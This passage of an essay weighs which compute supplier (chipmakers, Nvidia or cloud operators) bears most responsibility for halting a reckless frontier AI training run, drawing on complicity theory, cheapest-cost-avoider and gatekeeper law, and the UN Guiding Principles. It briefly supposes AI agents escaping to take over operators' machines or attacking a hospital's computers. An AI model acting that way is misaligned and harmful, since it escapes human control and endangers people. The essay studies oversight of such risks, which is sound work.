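| Chip factory (TSMC) | How many chips each designer orders | None; it can only stop making a designer's next chips | Months or longer | Very hard to replace |
| Chip designer (Nvidia) | Who buys its chips, and often which lab they are for | Can refuse the next order or withdraw support, but installed chips keep working | Months | Partly, with chips from Google, AMD and others |
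| Operator | The customer, the size of the job and when it started | Can cut off its own machines | Minutes to act, but perhaps hours or days to decide | Fairly easy before a contract; hard during a run, unless the lab has another large cluster |

The suppliers that know the most and can act fastest are also the easiest to replace, so ranking suppliers by responsibility requires weighing knowledge and speed against replaceability. Operators can also act more precisely, because they can cut off a single customer, while ASML or TSMC could only slow down the whole industry, including universities and hospitals that want the same chips.

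### Nvidia's say over its partners' customers

Nvidia may have more influence over who rents its chips than the table suggests. On July 1, 2026, it announced a program to sell chips on credit to operators that cannot afford to buy them outright. Nvidia also promises to rent back any capacity they can't resell, and takes a share of what the chips earn. In late August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of these deals after partners objected to its conditions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, one condition was that some operators could lease the chips only to customers Nvidia approved. The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) adds that Nvidia wanted operators to spread the capacity across several smaller AI firms instead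 of giving it all to one large customer.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia disputes the report. But Nvidia said only that the program "is still in place and continues to evolve", which responds to the claim about a pause but doesn't address the claim about approving customers.

If the report is right, upstream firms have more power than the argument for singling out operators assumes. A lab that Nvidia rejected would lose access to every operator under that condition, so it could not get around the rejection by asking another of them. The program is also big enough to matter to a frontier lab. Sharon AI, an Australian operator, signed up for as many as 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and another operator, Firmus, signed up for as many as 170,000. A lab might reserve 24,000 to 48,000 for one cluster.

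Approving a tenant is still different from stopping a run, and nothing in these reports suggests that Nvidia could switch off the chips once an approved customer had started training. The program also doesn't affect hyperscalers, which buy their chips outright and supply much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

In November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Here too, Nvidia reportedly influenced who gets computing in future, while existing customers could carry on as before.

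The premise about upstream firms is therefore too broad. None of them appears able to stop a run in progress, but a chip designer can sometimes keep a lab from getting the machines to start one. If Nvidia does vet its partners' customers for commercial reasons, it can hardly claim that checking whether those customers are dangerous is outside its role.

### Who would deserve blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a detailed way to grade how much blame someone deserves for contributing to another person's wrongdoing. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, writes their formula as

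blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew that what it was contributing to was wrong. A helper that "could and should have known" also meets the two knowledge conditions. If any of the three conditions fails completely, responsibility and blame are both zero. The last part adds blame for a helper that shares the wrongdoer's aims, but Lepora and Goodin hold that a helper can be complicit without sharing them.

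Because the formula multiplies its factors, even an indispensable supplier scores very low if it knows nothing of the run. Suppose a run has a badness of 1 and its suppliers don't share the lab's wrongful aims. An operator that has confirmed a whistleblower's evidence might have a responsibility of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.4, which gives a score of 0.36. ASML's contribution might be 0.9, but it knows nothing of the run, so its responsibility might be 0.01 and its score 0.009. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the operator's score depends on the evidence. If its responsibility was only 0.05 before the whistleblower wrote, its score was 0.02, close to ASML's.

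How easily a lab could replace an operator affects the weight of the operator's contribution. Lepora and Goodin measure how "central" a contribution is by the share of possible ways the wrong could happen in which the contribution is necessary, weighting each way by its probability. If a lab has a 50% chance of replacing an operator, the operator's machines are necessary in half the cases, so its centrality is 0.5. If the chance is 95%, its centrality is 0.05. Being easy to replace therefore reduces an operator's blame but doesn't remove it.

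Lepora and Goodin grade acts, so ASML's centrality depends on each sale of a machine to a factory that already has many. If ASML had not sold a particular machine, the lab would probably still have got its chips, and some other buyer would have waited longer. ASML's centrality would be 1 if all its sales were counted as a single act, since no frontier run could happen without its machines, but nobody could reasonably blame it for everything it sells.

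The other parts of a contribution mostly count against the operator:

- **Proximity** means how few chance events and decisions lie between the contribution and the wrong. An operator is very close to a reckless run, though it may be a long way from any later injury.
- **Frequency**, which Lepora and Goodin mention in their own summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), counts against a supplier that renews its help every hour.
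- **Responsiveness** means adjusting to what the wrongdoer does. An operator whose staff repair the cluster so that the run can continue is much more responsive than a factory that shipped the chips last year.
- **Planning role** counts in the operator's favor, because the lab designs the run. But Lepora and Goodin give the example of a scientist who does technical work on a nuclear bomb purely for pay, to someone else's specification, and consider him complicit too.

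Irreversibility counts more against upstream firms than against cloud operators, because a chip designer can't take back a sale, whereas an operator can stop providing compute at any time. The operator loses this advantage if it lets the run finish and the lab copies the weights elsewhere.

Lepora and Goodin also hold that a back-up assassin contributes to a murder even if the first assassin's shot kills the victim, because the back-up's shot would have been needed if the first gun had jammed. Likewise, an operator that knowingly keeps a spare cluster ready for a reckless training run would be contributing to it, even if the lab never used the cluster. An operator that would have agreed to host the run but was never asked would not be contributing.

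By this account, the operator is the most blameworthy supplier once it has good evidence of the danger. Before that, no supplier deserves much blame. The blame is only "pro tanto", meaning other considerations can outweigh it. An operator might be right, on balance, to keep a reckless customer so that it can impose safety tests, if it knows that a careless competitor is waiting to take the customer. Lepora and Goodin would still want the operator to admit that it is contributing to a wrong.

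### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi was more interested in who could prevent an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", than in who was at fault. In 1972, Calabresi and Hirschoff turned the idea into a test for strict liability, which makes someone pay for an accident even if they were not careless. Their test puts the cost on whichever party is best placed to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on the result.

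In an example from the Federalist Society's *best cost avoider*, a factory pollutes the air around a house. If the cheapest solution is for the household to move, the household is the best cost avoider, even though it was bothering no one. So an operator that should bear a cost under this test has not necessarily done anything wrong.

The lab would normally rank first by this test, and the operator would rank highest among the suppliers. An operator can stop one run without disrupting its other customers, whereas ASML could prevent a dangerous run only by holding up the whole industry years in advance. The operator is weak on the first half of the test, because it can't tell from its own measurements how dangerous a run is. But if it had to pay for accidents, it would have a strong reason to find out before renting anyone a large cluster.

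An operator's halt is less cost-effective when the lab can take its run elsewhere. Suppose a run would cause 100 expected deaths, and halting it leaves 100,000 chips idle for a week, which wastes about $84 million at the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in the spring. If the lab has a 50% chance of finding another cluster, the halt prevents 50 expected deaths, at a cost of about $1.7 million each. If the lab has a 95% chance, the halt prevents 5, at about $17 million each. These figures leave out the lab's own losses and any benefit from delay. In the second case, a supplier that could close off all the lab's alternatives at once would be a much cheaper avoider, if it could act in time.

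Reinier Kraakman, another legal scholar, addressed the problem of alternatives directly. A "gatekeeper" is a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its support, such as an accountant who refuses to approve a company's books. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should make such people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from. He thought the approach was likely to work under four conditions:

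1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter it.
2. Gatekeepers don't have enough incentive of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants and what alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

A reckless frontier run meets the first condition fairly well, because no lab could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and a fine would come too late. The second condition also holds, since an operator like SpaceX would give up billions of dollars a month.

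A single operator fails on the third. However careful the operator is, the lab may have another cluster or find another host. This is much less of a problem if a law binds all the operators within the lab's reach. Accountants work as gatekeepers for the same reason, since a dishonest company can change accountants but can't do without one.

Whether operators meet the fourth condition depends on what they have to detect. They can cheaply find a very large run or check that a lab has a certificate from an outside auditor. Working out what a model can do is expensive, and operators do not know how to do it. Kraakman's conditions therefore support a law that requires operators as a group to check simple facts, but give little support to relying on one operator to act voluntarily.

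Nvidia may also be a candidate for the most responsible supplier. A customer that depended on Nvidia-backed operators would need Nvidia's approval, just as the accountant's signature is needed. But Nvidia could not withdraw chips that were already running, and labs with access to Google's chips or a hyperscaler's machines could train without its approval.

### Who can change what the lab does

The United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to harm caused by a company or by its business partners. Under the principles, a company has leverage if it has "the ability to effect change in the wrongful practices" of whoever is causing the harm. What the company should do depends partly on how it is involved in the harm.

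A company that causes a harm should stop. If it contributes to a harm, it should stop its contribution and use whatever leverage it has to reduce the rest. If the harm is only linked to its products or services through a business relationship, the company should consider its leverage, how crucial the relationship is, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm people's rights. A company without enough leverage should try to get more, for instance by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

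An operator that knowingly hosts a reckless run is contributing to it. A chip designer that sold the same chips two years earlier, with no reason for suspicion, is probably only linked to it. If the lab can easily replace the operator, the operator's threat to leave gives it little leverage. But an operator that is contributing to the run should still stop, even if the lab will continue elsewhere.

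An operator might argue that it cannot afford to lose the lab as a customer. The commentary on the principles makes some allowance for "crucial" relationships, but its example is a relationship that provides an essential product or service the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. That describes a lab's dependence on its operator better than an operator's dependence on the lab's payments. Even in a crucial relationship, a company that stays while the abuse continues has to show that it is working to reduce the harm, and accept the legal and financial consequences.

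If responsibility depended only on leverage over a lab, cloud operators wouldn't always bear the most. A neocloud that supplies 2% of a lab's computing has very little leverage. Amazon and Google have a great deal over Anthropic, as large suppliers and as shareholders. In a chip shortage, Nvidia could have more influence than most operators over a lab that needs its next generation of chips.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young would have objected to searching for a single most responsible supplier. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) wrote about sweatshops. A garment worker in the Philippines may be several contracts away from the American store that sells the clothes, and nobody in between directs the whole system. Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to such a system shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy.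 She did not think this shared responsibility excused factory managers who had workers beaten.

In later work, Young named four things that help people decide what to do about such a responsibility:

- **Power** is their capacity to influence the process that produces the injustice.
- **Privilege** is how much they benefit from it.
- **Interest** is their stake in changing it. Young thought that the workers themselves had the strongest interest and shared the responsibility.
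- **Collective ability** is how readily they can act with others, for example through an existing organization.

Nvidia stands out on power and privilege. It supplies many of the operators, finances some of them, and is the world's most valuable company. Operators have a clearer interest in change, because an escaped AI agent could take over their machines. They could also act together through a common standard, within the limits of competition law. Under Young's criteria, Nvidia and the largest operators therefore share responsibility, more for changing how the industry works than for halting one run.

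Young's approach suits the race between labs better than a single reckless run, which has an obvious wrongdoer. But it deals well with the excuse that a refused customer will go elsewhere. Young observed that when a sweatshop closes, two more are likely to open somewhere else. She took this as a reason for people to act together, and it would be odd to treat it as a reason for each of them to do nothing.

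### The lab knows more and can stop sooner

If knowledge and power determine responsibility, the lab nearly always ranks above the operator because it has more of both. The lab designs the run, tests the model and reads the logs, and it can stop its own jobs more precisely than an operator can. The claim that operators are the most responsible therefore makes sense only when they are compared with other suppliers.

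The lab's large share of responsibility doesn't make the operator's share small, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. Lepora and Goodin base each person's blame on how bad the wrong is, not on how much blame the main wrongdoer deserves. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does something worse than Sam does, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Similarly, an operator that received solid evidence of a danger and kept it from the lab could be more to blame than the lab's staff, who knew nothing about it.

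The operator is not always the supplier that knows the most. A company that a lab hires to test its models, such as Irregular, may learn far more about what a model can do than the operator ever will, but it usually can't shut anything down. If responsibility follows both knowledge and power, it is unclear which company is more responsible. In practice, they depend on each other, because the tester has the evidence and only the operator can act on it by shutting down the run. If they have no agreed way to communicate, perhaps because of the tester's confidentiality agreement, only the lab can connect them.

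### Choosing not to know

If knowledge and power bring responsibility, an operator can try to avoid it by giving up both. It could delete the software that recognizes training, stop asking customers about their safety tests, and sign contracts that leave it no right to suspend a run. It could also divide a site among several companies so that none is clearly in charge. An honest operator that did none of this would bear more responsibility than its careless competitor, and probably higher costs.

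The phrase "could and should have known" works much like constructive knowledge in law. Under it, an operator that could have learned of a danger by asking a few questions is responsible even if it never asked.

An operator might go further and make itself unable to see inside a run, for example by using confidential computing. Lepora and Goodin accept that people cannot be expected to have known what they had no way of knowing. The operator therefore seems not to be responsible if one considers only the moment when the danger arises.

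An operator that can't observe or halt a run can still be judged for the earlier decision to give up that ability, just as a drunk driver is responsible for hitting a child he was too drunk to see. When an operator chooses a technology or signs a contract, it can usually foresee what it is giving up. Confidential computing has a good purpose, and an operator that offers it can still require proof that the lab has run certain tests. Giving up every right to halt a run after an escape is much harder to justify, unless the lab would accept nothing less and every other operator would agree to the same terms.

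Rules can also weaken the incentive to remain ignorant by basing a company's duties on its role, for example by requiring every company that rents out a cluster above a certain size to ask the same questions. Strict liability goes further, because an operator would have to pay for a disaster whether or not it knew of the danger. But it could make operators refuse labs that had done nothing wrong, and no operator could pay for the worst disasters.

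An operator can give up power without dodging responsibility. If it leaves the AI business, it stops contributing, which is what a critic would want if the customer is reckless, though it may still have to consider who will take over its clusters. An operator that keeps renting to the customer and gives up only its ability to intervene has a much weaker defense.

### Judging a competitor

A private company has no public mandate to decide whether a lab's conduct is acceptable. Amazon's managers, for example, weren't elected to judge Anthropic, and Anthropic can't remove them. Cloud operators also have conflicting interests. Google competes with Anthropic, which could lead it to exaggerate a danger, but it also owns part of Anthropic, which could lead it to overlook one. Elon Musk, who has claimed a right to take computing back from an AI that harms humanity, is training a rival AI himself.

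Legal scholars have noticed the same problem in other industries where the government relies on private companies to police their business partners. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes such policing as a promising tool for regulators who lack resources. But Van Loo warns that, if poorly designed, it will create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

Nobody needs a mandate to stop helping with a wrong. A printer can refuse to print a swindler's brochures without being a judge, because he is only deciding what his own press will do. This argument is weaker for larger companies. Four companies will receive most of Anthropic's committed cloud spending, and if one of them refused to continue, it could be deciding whether a competitor can train its next model.

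An operator can reduce the problem by leaving less to its own judgment. The contract can name verifiable events that justify a halt, and an independent evaluator can decide whether one has happened. The United Nations principles similarly recommend outside expert advice, more strongly as situations become more complex. If agents are attacking a hospital's computers, there is no time for an outside evaluation, and the operator should first pause the machines running the agents. It can then ask for a review within a day or two, compensate the lab if the pause was wrong, and wait for the review before deciding whether to terminate the contract.

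None of this gives a company democratic authority, so a law would be better. But that is no reason to prefer upstream firms such as Nvidia, which lack that authority too. If the Financial Times is right, Nvidia restricted its partners' customers through verbal instructions, which a rejected customer would find very hard to challenge. Some Nvidia employees worried that its financing program could attract antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters.

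### The case on blame

The claim that operators deserve the most blame is most convincing when an operator has specific knowledge. Suppose an operator's managers confirm a whistleblower's evidence but keep the cluster running for six more weeks because the lab pays on time. During that time, they know what they are helping with and could stop in minutes. Nvidia, even with the same evidence, would have no more computing time to withhold.

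However, no such case is publicly known. An operator usually knows that a run is large and that labs have warned about AI in general. Nvidia's managers have heard the same warnings and often know which lab their chips are for. Knowing that a lab is about to train a large model differs too little from watching it do so to justify much difference in blame.

Other suppliers can behave worse than an operator that asked sensible questions and received false answers. A reseller might hide the final customer's name from the operator. A testing company might tone down an alarming result to keep a client. A chip designer might finance a new operator so that a lab other operators had turned away could get a cluster. Blame depends on what each company knew and did, so operators are not always the most to blame.

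### The case on the duty to act

The claim is stronger when it concerns a duty to act, because such a duty does not require that anyone has done wrong. Once a run has started, the operator is the only one of the four suppliers in the table that can end it before it finishes. Its duty starts well before any alarm, because it can prepare with little effort or expense. It can negotiate a right to halt and test that the switch works, while ASML has nothing comparable to prepare.

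The best argument against holding operators most responsible is that duties should go to whoever can make the most difference, and a single operator may make little difference if the lab has other clusters. Nvidia's sales staff could reportedly change the terms for partners in many places with a few conversations, while an operator can set only its own terms. Someone who wanted safer training across the industry might reasonably start with Nvidia or a legislature.

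This argument is persuasive for clusters not yet built. Nvidia could ask its partners to rent large clusters only to labs that have passed an independent safety test, and a lab would find that harder to avoid than one operator's refusal. The argument is much weaker for a run already under way, because conditions on next year's chips won't stop it. An operator that has good evidence in the middle of a run can't leave the decision to its suppliers, and should halt the run itself if the lab won't.
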